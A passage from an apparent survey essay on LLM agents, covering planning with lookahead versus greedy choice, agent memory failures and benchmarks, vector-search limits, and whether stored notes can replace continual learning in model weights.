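| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The greedy agent takes A because $0.9 > 0.4$, and gets nothing. It would still choose A if the reward for B were a million instead of 10, because the score doesn't depend on the reward. Their first proof shows that for any greedy policy that prefers one action to another, it is possible to construct a situation in which that preference loses an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

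Keeping several options open doesn't reliably help if the score used to choose them is wrong. Beam search, for example, extends the few partial plans with the highest scores so far and drops the rest. Suppose it keeps three plans, and the agent can choose B or any of four actions like A, which each score 0.9, higher than B. After the first step, the beam holds three of the bad actions, and B has been dropped before its reward could appear. A beam of 100 would fail in the same way with 101 bad actions.

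Lookahead solves the example. The agent simulates both actions to the end, adds up the rewards, and finds that A is worth $0 + 0$ and B is worth $0 + 10$. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, although it counts two rewards. An agent that counted only the first reward would see 0 for both actions, and would choose A again if it broke the tie by local score.

Lookahead can therefore fail too if it stops too soon. In a task of $H$ steps, an agent that counts only the next $k$ rewards can lose at least

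$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. With ten steps, two rewards counted and a maximum reward of 10, the worst-case loss is at least 30. Planning a little way ahead is no guarantee against a trap slightly further on.

Wang and colleagues built a planner called FLARE based on these ideas. Like RAP, it uses Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each, and a language model judges each simulated path as a whole. FLARE then takes one action and plans again from the new situation, so it can abandon a bad plan.

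The researchers tested FLARE mainly on questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. The greedy agent took a misleading first step 55.6% of the time, and FLARE did so 17.8% of the time. After a first mistake, the greedy agent still reached the right answer in 5.4% of cases, compared with 29.7% for FLARE. On CWQ, a set of complex questions, average accuracy across four models and two agent designs rose from 59.8% to 71.8% with FLARE. When the researchers forced every method to start with a correct action, the differences disappeared, which is good evidence that early choices caused them.

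### Do the proofs apply to reasoning models?

The proofs are correct, but they assume very little about the local score, which Wang and colleagues say need not reflect later rewards. If it did, greedy choice would work. In the example, an agent whose scores were the true totals would give A a 0 and B a 10, and pick B without simulating anything. A chess master's first instinct is also a local score, and it is usually good because thousands of earlier games have shaped it.

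The comparison also favors the agent that looks ahead, which has a perfect simulator and knows the true rewards, while the greedy agent's scores may be worthless. With a faulty simulator, lookahead could easily choose the worse action. The proofs therefore show that a score that ignores the future is unreliable, but they don't show whether a trained model's scores ignore the future.

The experiments don't settle that either, because "reasoning" in them means taking the action with the highest immediate score. The models tested on the database questions were two sizes of LLaMA, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, none of which had the training that produced o1 and its successors. A trained reasoning model can write "if I take A, I get nothing; if I take B, I get 10" before it answers. It writes this one word at a time, but it has still compared two outcomes before acting.

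One result in the same paper supports this reply. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands, an agent that had learned to think using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. Across 200 tasks, that is a difference of less than one task. Wang and colleagues answer that such training does the planning in advance and leaves the agent less able to revise a choice later. That may be true, but it made almost no difference to the agent's success rate here.

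Mazes give a more direct comparison, since researchers can switch reasoning on and off in the same model. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15% of mazes without reasoning and 92% with a low level of it. This gain is hard to explain if reasoning only picks the most attractive next step. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved 4% with or without reasoning, so having a reasoning mode doesn't ensure that a model will use it to search.

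The large planning test also includes a natural trap in Spanner, where the agent walks down a one-way corridor and can't go back for a spanner it left behind. An agent that headed straight for the nuts would get stuck, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 tasks. They could have done this without planning ahead, by picking up everything on the way. The models did badly in Sokoban, which has traps that no simple habit avoids. But they also trailed in Miconic, where an elevator that goes to the wrong floor can just go back, so traps can't fully explain their failures.

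The sliding puzzles suggest that the best models are somewhere between a greedy agent and a thorough planner. They always reach the goal, which an agent that chose each move without looking ahead would be unlikely to do over 60 moves, but they don't compare enough complete routes to find a short one. Wang and colleagues' argument is strongest against agents that act before thinking, and whether an agent does that depends partly on how developers build its harness.

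### Letting a planner do the search

An agent that can write the problem in PDDL can hand the search to a classical planner, just as a person with a hard scheduling problem would use software. On this view, $P$ is a property of the whole agent, so the model's weakness at long searches matters much less.

A search program that uses a heuristic written by a language model can guarantee a shortest plan, which a language model alone can't. The heuristic must be admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the distance to the goal. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics written by a language model with proofs that they are admissible, and conventional software then does the exhaustive search.

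Monti and colleagues report that, in tests by Valmeekam's group, o1-preview solved about 10–12% of Sokoban tasks alone and about 43% with outside planning software.

The agent still has to describe the problem correctly, and in an unfamiliar environment it would have to discover the rules first. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a planner and a complete, human-written set of Sokoban rules, so it only had to write down the layout of each corridor. Its accuracy improved only modestly. It made seven syntax errors in 320 runs, so the planner could nearly always read the problem. But the model often got the layout wrong, and the planner then returned a valid plan for a corridor of the wrong length.

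## Can agents find and use what they have stored?

A bad memory can spoil a good plan, as it did for the agent that deleted the `full_name` column. To benefit from a fact, an agent has to record it correctly, find it again, check whether it is still true, and act on it.

### Five ways to fail

The `full_name` agent failed at the first step because it heard about the mobile app but didn't record it. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) measured how much such gaps reduce accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, processed one long conversation using Zep, a memory system that turns conversations into a graph of facts. With the graph it had written, GPT-4o-mini answered 43% of the questions about the conversation correctly. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, answered only 45% correctly with the same graph, but 87% with a graph it had written itself.

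An agent can also record a fact wrongly. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) gives the example of a woman who planned to found an academy. The memory system recorded that she "is actively building" it. It also recorded that her friends supported the project, when they had only been supportive in general. In tests on three models, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, which is nearly as bad as deleting a memory the question depends on.

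Tidying up notes can introduce errors too. In *Useful memories become faulty*, GPT-5.4 often merged notes on different kinds of puzzle when it had to rewrite its notes after every puzzle. When rewriting was optional, it sorted the notes into the six kinds of puzzle, but only after 568 examples.

Sometimes an agent has stored a fact but its search misses it. In a shopping task from He, Wang and colleagues' *MemoryArena* (2026), an agent had bought a television and a compact soundbar and needed a wall mount. Under the task's rules, a compact soundbar is compatible with an articulating mount but not a low-profile one. The agent's keyword search didn't return the soundbar's details, so the agent bought the low-profile mount. The same model chose correctly when it had the whole history in its context window.

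A successful search can also return outdated information. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gives an agent a one-line note about a constraint, based on a record from day 31. A newer record withdraws the constraint on day 68, but nobody updates the note, and the agent has to make a decision on day 79. It could find the newer record with a single request, but it would have to use one of its few checks on a note that looks sound.

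Finally, an agent can have the right fact in its context window and fail to use it. In one travel task in MemoryArena, Jasmine wants a breakfast that costs within 10% of Rebecca's $48 lunch, at a restaurant with a higher rating. One agent had about 20,000 characters of earlier plans in its context window, including the $48 price, and picked a $19 breakfast. Another agent, whose memory system gave it a summary of about 3,000 characters, picked a $45 breakfast.

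A better search would have prevented only one of these mistakes, the purchase of the wrong wall mount.

### What vector search can't return

Searching by vector similarity limits which passages can come back together.

Suppose an agent stores four memories as two-dimensional vectors, which lie around a circle in the order A, B, C, D. A question is also a point on the circle, and the agent retrieves the two memories nearest to it. It can retrieve A with B, B with C, C with D, or D with A. It can never retrieve A with C, because B or D is always nearer to the question than one of them. With a third dimension, the agent can retrieve every pair of four memories, but not every pair of five.

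Oddly, a few more dimensions solve it for any number of memories. If a question needs $k$ memories, about $2k$ dimensions are enough in principle, but only if the computer can tell apart scores that differ by a vanishingly small amount. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit for the realistic case, where the right documents have to beat the others by a clear gap. Scores run from $-1$ to $1$, and the required gap is $2\gamma$. A system that can return every possible group of $k$ documents out of $n$ needs at least this many dimensions:

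$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

Each group needs its own question vector. Two question vectors that pick out different groups by that gap must be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions can be that far from each other.

With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, a system needs at least 12 dimensions to return any pair, 425 to return any 100 documents and 3,296 to return any 1,000. The largest embedding models that researchers use have about 4,096 dimensions, and web search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000. The limit therefore matters for searches that need many documents at once. It matters less for an agent retrieving ten notes out of 10,000, which requires at least 33 dimensions.

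The minimum is optimistic, so Weller and colleagues also had a computer position the vectors freely, using the correct answers. With 45 dimensions, it could make every pair from about 600 documents retrievable. They extrapolate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for every pair from about 4 million.

Real embedding models do much worse. The LIMIT test consists of short profiles of what people like and questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each question has two profiles as right answers. The small version has 46 profiles, and its questions cover nearly every possible pair of them. The full version adds almost 50,000 profiles that are never the right answer.

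| Search method | Right answers in the top 2, 46 profiles | Right answers in the top 100, 50,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per profile) | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 97.8% | 93.6% |

The theorem can't explain the results on the small version. Twelve dimensions are enough for 46 profiles when a computer places the vectors freely, but these models fail with thousands of dimensions. When the researchers trained another embedding model, which isn't in the table, on similar examples, it barely improved. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models must have other weaknesses, so the test is better evidence against current embedding models than for the importance of the theorem.

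Keyword search isn't a full solution. When the words for things people liked were replaced with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90% and it did worse than most of the embedding models. With the original wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 profiles at once and answered all 1,000 questions correctly. This suggests using a search that takes little compute to narrow down the profiles, then having a language model read the ones that are left.

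All of these tests tell the system what to look for. Nobody waiting at home for Newman's cable technician asks who had trouble parking.

### When the facts change

An out-of-date memory can be worse than none. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses a tool for a task and remembers which tools worked. The accepted tool then changes without warning. After a full reversal, an agent that only ever added to its memory succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. The agent with memory kept finding its old successes, which matched the task perfectly, and repeating them. The results were almost the same, 20% and 30%, when the agent had to open real data files.

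The repair was to let new evidence cancel old memories. Each memory in TEPA has a key, such as the type of task, and a value, such as the tool that worked. TEPA counts how often the value has held ($s$) and how often it has failed ($f$), and estimates how reliable it is:

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}.$$

TEPA revokes a memory if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate falls below 34%. The second rule matters more for a well-established memory, since a tool that had worked 20 times would have to fail 49 times before $q$ fell below 0.3. A revoked memory goes into an archive, where a person can inspect it but the agent's ordinary search can't find it. Revoking memories this way raised success after the reversal to 95%, and most of the remaining failures came in the first few attempts. With revocation switched off, success fell back to 21%.

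The agent in this experiment was a fixed program without a language model. It kept using a bad memory until a rule removed it, whereas a language model might detect that a tool had just failed three times in a row. The experiment is good evidence that an append-only memory can do harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens to real agents.

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions where later statements replaced earlier ones. It answered 58% correctly with an append-only memory and 89% with TEPA. Simply overwriting the old fact also scored 89%, so TEPA's added complexity did not improve accuracy when the new fact was stated outright. When an answer required combining several facts, the model scored only 4% with TEPA.

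Other studies confirm that language models often give outdated answers. *MoM* (2026) reports a test of the same kind, in which a model with every statement in its context window still gave the old value for about 80% of the questions whose answers had changed. A larger context window would not fix this, since the model already had all the statements.

Problems with outdated facts can be simple to fix. *StaleBench* (2026) found that one memory library's default settings no longer included the mechanism researchers usually cite for replacing old facts. A small wrapper with no language model raised the scores of two releases of the library by 18.0 and 36.7 points.

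Correcting a stored fact may not be enough, because the agent may already have drawn conclusions from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), accuracy was 90.7% when the harness corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when it also removed the conclusion.

These methods work only if new evidence arrives. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) considers an environment that changes without notifying the agent, which can find out only by checking. Checking takes time and money, so the agent has to decide which memories to trust, which to check and which problems to solve again from scratch.

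### Tests that require action

Older memory tests mostly consist of questions about past conversations. LoCoMo uses long chats between two people, and LongMemEval uses chats between a user and an assistant. Some LongMemEval questions require the current value of a fact that has changed, and others require combining information from several sessions.

Agents now do very well on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. In Peng's test, one agent correctly answered 99% of the questions about a LoCoMo conversation, and its only miss was due to an error in the answer key, which credited a painting to the wrong person. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent using GPT-5-mini, which is far from the best model available, scored 93% on a subset of LongMemEval's shorter version and 89% on a subset of the longer one.

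These tests are easier than real work because the question tells the agent what to look for. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) leaves details out of a request, so the agent has to realise that it should look for them in memory. MemoryArena goes further, with 701 tasks, each with about seven linked sessions. Agents shop for compatible products, plan group trips, search the web under a growing list of conditions, and work through derivations from mathematics and physics research papers.

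| Benchmark | History | Best score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | About 16,000 tokens | 99%, on one conversation | Fits easily in a context window |
| LongMemEval | 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens | 93% and 89%, on subsets | Tells the agent what to look for |
| MemoryArena | About seven linked sessions | 26%, averaged over five kinds of task | All-or-nothing scoring |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Up to 115 million tokens | 72.5% | Questions only, with no action |

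Claude Sonnet 4.6 with vector search scored the 26% in MemoryArena. The best result with GPT-5-mini was 20%. Both models are well behind current ones, so these scores don't show how well the best agents would do today.

The scoring also makes the agents look worse than they are. Every agent's success rate on the travel tasks rounds to zero, yet Sonnet 4.6 with the full history satisfied 89% of the individual constraints. Each traveller's itinerary has 30 slots, so an agent that gets most of them right will still almost never produce a perfect plan.

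At least one of the search tasks looks badly designed. In its first step, the agent has to find a person whose first degree and postgraduate degrees came from different universities, which is true of millions of people. GPT-5-mini chose Barack Obama. Later steps added conditions, including a paper co-written with the winner of a geobiology award. The agent would have done better to forget its first answer, but it still named Obama at the end, with 95% confidence.

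To separate finding facts from using them, He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of all earlier steps and short notes on how to do the work. Success rose from 1% to about 3% in shopping, from 0% to 5% in travel, from 6% to 11% in web search and from 26% to 42% in mathematics. For these agents, missing facts were only a small part of the problem. This seems to be evidence that memory isn't enough, though someone who thinks memory and planning are enough could fairly reply that these agents also planned poorly and had weak base models.

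Using a fact is much easier when the task is just to answer a question. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence for 306 LongMemEval questions, and the model got 270 right. In 16 of the 36 it got wrong, it failed to track how a fact had changed.

LongMemEval-V2, by Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), tests knowledge of an organisation's software that an experienced colleague would have, such as how its pages are laid out and which problems keep recurring. The history contains up to 500 records of an agent working on websites. When OpenAI's Codex searched the raw files for evidence, 69.3% of answers were correct, and extra instructions and scripts raised this to 72.5%. When Codex received only the files that contained the answers, it got about 90% right, so finding the evidence seems to be the larger difficulty. The exception was questions about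 recurring problems, where Codex got only 52% right even with the correct files.

### Searching the complete log

An agent that keeps a complete log can't lose a fact by failing to write it down or by summarising it badly. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), a post for the software vendor Hatchery, argues that a memory system should keep such a log unaltered, build layers of derived views on top of it, and compress only when the agent has a question to answer. Kumar reports that an agent querying its own log matches or beats specialised memory systems on all the major benchmarks, and that for strong models, adding dreaming does not improve on using the log alone.

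The title refers to a 2019 essay in which Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. Hatchery has an obvious stake in the subject, but independent tests mostly support Kumar.

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a keyword search over unaltered chat logs. The model could search up to four times, narrow the search by date, and read the messages around each match. It averaged 58.2% across six sets of questions, compared with 53.2% for HippoRAG 2, the best of the structured memory systems, and 25.1% for Mem0, a popular system that extracts facts from conversations. A single keyword search scored 48.8%, so letting the model direct the search added about nine points. Li and colleagues took the other systems' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those systems, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

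Peng compared the approaches directly, but on only one LoCoMo conversation with 152 questions. The coding agents Pi, Codex and Claude Code searched the conversation as a file.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the context window | 74% | 92% | 95% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% |
| Zep | 43% | 51% | 87% |
| Pi | 63% | 91% | 99% |
| Codex | 28% | 88% | 98% |
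| Claude Code | 29% | 91% | 97% |

With the weakest model, Mem0 did best and two of the coding agents did very poorly. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever opened the file in Claude Code, and in Codex it failed to open the file for about a quarter of the questions. With the strongest model the order reversed, but most of the coding agents' lead came from photo captions that only they could read. On the 88 questions that didn't involve photos, Pi scored 100%, and Mem0, Codex and Claude Code each scored 99%.

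It is therefore safer to conclude that log search matches specialised memory when the model is strong. Log search can also be much cheaper. With Opus 5.5, Pi's whole run cost $6.95, while Mem0 spent $25.88 extracting facts before answering any questions. Mem0 also cost more per question, so asking more questions wouldn't have closed the gap.

The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that log search also works on histories far too long for any context window, but it was slow. Codex took about three minutes per question. Their best vector-search system took 26 seconds and scored 57.8%. That system used a smaller model to control its searches, so some of Codex's lead may have come from its larger model.

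In 2018, Greg Wayne and colleagues at DeepMind built MERLIN, an agent for three-dimensional virtual environments that it could only partly see. They found that a large memory wasn't enough, because the agent had to store the right information in the right format. MERLIN learned what to store by trying to predict what it would observe, and it outperformed agents that learned this from rewards alone. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this finding, since it did best with facts that Mem0 had already extracted. Opus 5.5 seems able to put a raw log into a useful form as it reads, which makes the stored format less important, though the log still has to contain the right information.

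A complete log doesn't help an agent that has no reason to search it, like the one that deleted `full_name`. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tries to solve this with a second agent that watches the first and reminds it of things it is about to ignore. In one airline task, a reminder of the company's policy stopped the first agent from making a forbidden change to a basic-economy booking. This might work for the cable technician too, if the second agent could tell that the parking was worth mentioning.

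## Can stored notes replace learning in the model's weights?

An agent could find the right note every time and still be no better at its job than on its first day. Similarly, someone with a diagram of the keyboard taped to their desk can look up every letter but still types slowly. Touch typists learn to hit the right keys through practice, and they often can't say where a given letter is.

The gap between fact and skill is smaller for a language model than for a person, because a model can often follow new instructions well the first time it reads them. Given the rules of an unfamiliar cipher, for example, it can start encrypting messages without practice. Notes can therefore stand in for many skills that someone can write down. They are less promising for skills that experts can't fully explain, such as sensing that a patch will cause trouble later even though it passes every test.

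An agent's chance of taking action $a$ in task $x$ depends on its context $c$ and its weights $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c).$$

Notes change $c$, and training changes $\theta$. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts both as continual learning if the change lasts and affects later behaviour. The stricter definition counts only changes to $\theta$. Either way, the practical question is whether changing $c$ can do everything that changing $\theta$ can.

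### Why the weights stay frozen

The best-known obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites old abilities. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 after training a small network to add 1 to a number and then to add 2. The network soon lost the ability to add 1.

Training on a new task $B$ moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error $L_B$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the error on an old task $A$ changes by about

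$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

The old task also improves if the two gradients point roughly the same way, but it gets worse if they conflict, because their product is then negative. Suppose a model has a single weight that should be 2 for task $A$ and 5 for task $B$. Training on $B$ moves it to 5, and the squared error on $A$ rises from 0 to 9. A large network usually has settings that suit both tasks, but training on $B$ alone doesn't favor them. Developers avoid the problem before release by mixing old and new examples, which is harder for an agent that has only today's work to learn from.

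One deployment also yields little data. An agent that does ten tasks a day, each with 500,000 tokens of reading, reasoning and results, produces 5 million tokens a day. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which the agent would need nearly 20,000 years to produce. Adjusting a trained model takes far less data than building one, sometimes only a few hundred examples. But those examples usually include correct answers, which an agent doesn't get for most of its work.

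*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the biggest practical drawback of changing a model's weights is that the model loses its certification. Before a company relies on a model, people measure its abilities, try to make it misbehave and test it with other software, and the results apply only to the exact weights tested. The paper proposes a training method that leaves the released file unchanged, though a safety reviewer would still want to know how the model's behaviour had changed. Notes change behaviour too, but a person can read them and delete the bad ones.

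A model with frozen weights is also cheaper to run, since a provider can process many customers' requests together on one copy. A company with its own retrained copy would lose some of that saving and have to repeat the training whenever a better model came out.

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) suggests a compromise modeled on sleep. The model keeps the day's facts and corrections in its context window, trains on them overnight, and starts the next morning with the window empty. This would avoid repeated summaries, which lose detail each time, but the nightly training could still overwrite other things the model has learned.

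### Getting by on notes

Prosaic continual learning, a proposal from 2026, does not update the model's weights during use. After each task, the agent writes short notes that stay in its context window permanently, such as "this client's invoices use European dates". It also saves long documentation to disk, and later copies of the agent use the notes to find it. Every few months, the developer releases a better model, which inherits the notes and documentation and tidies them up.

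Coding agents already work roughly like this. The main addition is training the model to write useful notes. The model finishes a task and writes its notes $N$, and fresh copies with those notes then attempt $n$ further tasks, some similar to the original and some unrelated. The reward is their average score $s_i$ minus a penalty for length:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i - \lambda |N|.$$

The unrelated tasks train the model to ignore notes that don't apply, and the penalty stops it from recording everything it encountered. The training scheme is still a sketch and hasn't been tested. The hard part is predicting what information a fresh copy of the model will lack.

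The permanent notes have to fit in the context window. With a window of 1,000,000 tokens and 500,000 set aside for the current task, the agent has 500,000 left for notes. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, it fills that space in

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}.$$

At 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. This lower rate seems more realistic for most jobs, because few workers learn 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) of information every day that they must keep in mind at all times.

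Whether the plan works depends on how fast the notes grow. Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days. At 10,000 tokens a day, the notes reach the 500,000-token limit 40 days before the next model arrives. At 1,000 a day, the agent adds 90,000 tokens between releases. If each new model shortens the notes it inherits to a fraction $f$ of their length, the total just before a release levels off at $90{,}000/(1-f)$. That total stays within the limit if $f is at most 0.82$, so each new model needs to cut the notes by only 18%, even if context windows never grow.

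Whether the notes are any good is a bigger worry than whether they fit. *Continual Learning Bench* measures what an agent gains from experience as a share of what it could have gained:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}.$$

In one of its tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The names in the database are deliberately obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that learns these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, a migration changes some of the names and formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

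Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its complete history in the context window performed best across all six areas, achieving 25.4% of the possible gain. With a notepad that it updated itself, the same model achieved 18.2% and scored barely higher overall than GPT-5.4 with no memory. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, achieved 8.6% and cost the most to run, at $62.80. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

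This counts against notes, but only moderately. An agent can use its complete history only while it fits in the context window, and the proposal is for agents whose history is much too long for that. On the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which compacts its history automatically, had the same average gain as using the complete history. These models are also several releases old, and the proposed training would improve note-writing.

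### The case for a model that keeps changing

Ben Thompson defines AGI as "AI that learns continuously," which excludes systems that rely on stored notes instead of updating their weights. In Stratechery, he calls neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude AGI because neither updates its weights as the world changes. A note could have corrected the outdated memory-chip prices in his home-server example, but many other beliefs depend on those prices, such as whether to repair an old laptop or rent a server instead of buying one.

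Working out which beliefs to revise when one fact changes is a version of the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. If the new fact is stored in a note, the model has to infer its consequences each time it answers. Training could in principle store those consequences in the weights, but training on a new price isn't guaranteed to correct the advice about laptops.

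Thompson built an agent to keep notes on what he was working on and what was waiting for him, then a similar one for his assistant, and he calls the effect transformational. Reece accepts Thompson's definition but thinks current memory already comes close to meeting it.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general argument. They started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation. The best approximation depends on where the agent is and what is happening around it, so the agent has to keep revising it. Sutton thinks all learning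 is continual, which makes the phrase "continual learning" redundant.

More computing power may not help. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it also lets a system sense the world in finer detail, which gives the system more to model. *The World Is Bigger!* formalizes this argument with an agent that is part of its environment and so remains limited however large it gets. The rival platonic representation hypothesis holds that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same underlying description of reality. If that is right, a well-trained model should need much less relearning when it meets something new.

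Sutton and Javed are probably right that the world is too big for any fixed model. But their argument implies only that *something* in the agent has to keep changing, and notes change every day. The argument works much better against an agent with no memory than against one with 500,000 tokens of notes, unlimited documentation and a new base model every few months. To rule out notes, they would also need to show that some of what an agent must learn can't be written down, or that the agent can't use written knowledge quickly enough.

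### The zero for long-term memory

GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage under the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The ten points cover linking unrelated things (4), remembering the gist of stories and events (3) and remembering exact wording or designs (3). GPT-4 also scored 0 on all three.

The tester presents some information, then asks about it in a new session, often after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The AI might have to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, name at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words, or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned two days earlier. In some tests, the tester waits a week and checks whether the AI still follows a preference, such as always using the Oxford comma, without a reminder.

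External notes almost certainly don't count. The rules require testers to disable external tools, with internet search given as the example. They don't mention note files, but Hendrycks and colleagues say elsewhere that retrieval from a store masks the lack of a real memory for experience. The zero is therefore less informative than it looks, because even a very capable model has nowhere to keep a story for two days if its weights are frozen, its context window is empty and it has no tools.

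An agent with notes would probably pass many of the individual tests now, because note files are best at storing details such as a phone number or a preference for Oxford commas. The project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still has no later scores to confirm this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reanalyses the same results using averages that penalise low scores more heavily, but tests no new model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, notes that nobody has directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed abilities.

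*Continual Learning* concludes from the score of zero that nobody can forecast AGI, because an ability that stays at zero has no trend to extend. This overstates what the score can show, since a test that bans notes would give 0 to every frozen model, including one whose notes had improved enough for it to run a business.

### Experiments on learning in the weights

Besides forgetting old tasks, networks that keep training can become worse at learning new ones, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2024 paper in *Nature* by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary training, accuracy on each new task fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a simple linear model.

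Their remedy, continual backpropagation, restarts a few of the least useful units as training goes on. It keeps a running estimate $u$ of each unit's usefulness, based on the unit's output $h$ and the weights $w_k$ that carry that output onward:

$$u \leftarrow \beta u + (1-\beta)\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $\beta$ sets how slowly the estimate changes. A unit with a low $u$ affects almost nothing downstream. The method gives it fresh random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the restart doesn't immediately disturb the network. With this change, the network kept learning new tasks well over thousands of them.

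Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. The picture experiment doesn't show that, because it scored the network only on each new task, not on the old ones. The networks were also far smaller than language models. Restarting a unit that looks useless could even cause forgetting, because the unit might hold something the agent will need later.

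*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) did measure forgetting in a language model. It ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model, through three unrelated subjects in turn: using tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. For each of the first two subjects, let $S$ be the model's score just after studying it and $F$ its score at the end. The average effect of later training on those subjects is

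$$\frac{(F_1 - S_1) + (F_2 - S_2)}{2}.$$

A model that scored 70% on finance after studying it and 40% after moving on to biology would contribute $-30$ points.

The worst forgetting occurred with GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology. An agent with frozen weights can therefore still forget if it keeps overwriting its notes. Saving the finance instructions in a separate file would avoid this, if the agent knew when to open the file. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which examples of one task in the context window can interfere with another task.

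The best method for keeping old skills was self-distillation (SDFT), which did change the weights. The previous version of the model acts as a teacher, and training pulls the new version toward the teacher's answers while it learns the new subject. SDFT was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels.

The same tendency to keep old answers became a weakness when facts changed. The researchers took four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, trained the model on facts that had changed between them, and tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an answer matches the correct one. SDFT blended old and new information, which lowered its score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the changed facts best, reaching 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a form of reinforcement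 learning, had the largest gain of any weight-updating method, 6.2 points on one snapshot, without the same damage to unchanged facts.

A top score of 0.24 is poor. An agent that looked up the current Wikipedia page would presumably do far better, so storing simple facts in the weights looks like a mistake.

Training the weights worked better than writing notes when the lesson was hard to state. In one test, the model read companies' annual reports, one year at a time from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. By the end, SDFT was about 62% accurate on later years, compared with roughly 50% for the untrained model. GEPA's instructions filled up with generic financial advice, and its accuracy fell. Notes should be least suited to this kind of learning, because the signal in any one report is too weak to provide a lesson worth writing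 down. The result needs repeating, though, since a model that had only learned to guess "rise" more often would also do well in years when most shares went up.

### Notes and weights on the same tasks

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, which compares learning in context with learning in weights from the same experience. Their agent used Qwen3.5-9B, another small model, on 109 tasks in four environments: fixing bugs in a Python library, managing files through an app, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing database queries. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and they scored these before it learned from them, so a higher score had to come from what it had learned on earlier tasks.

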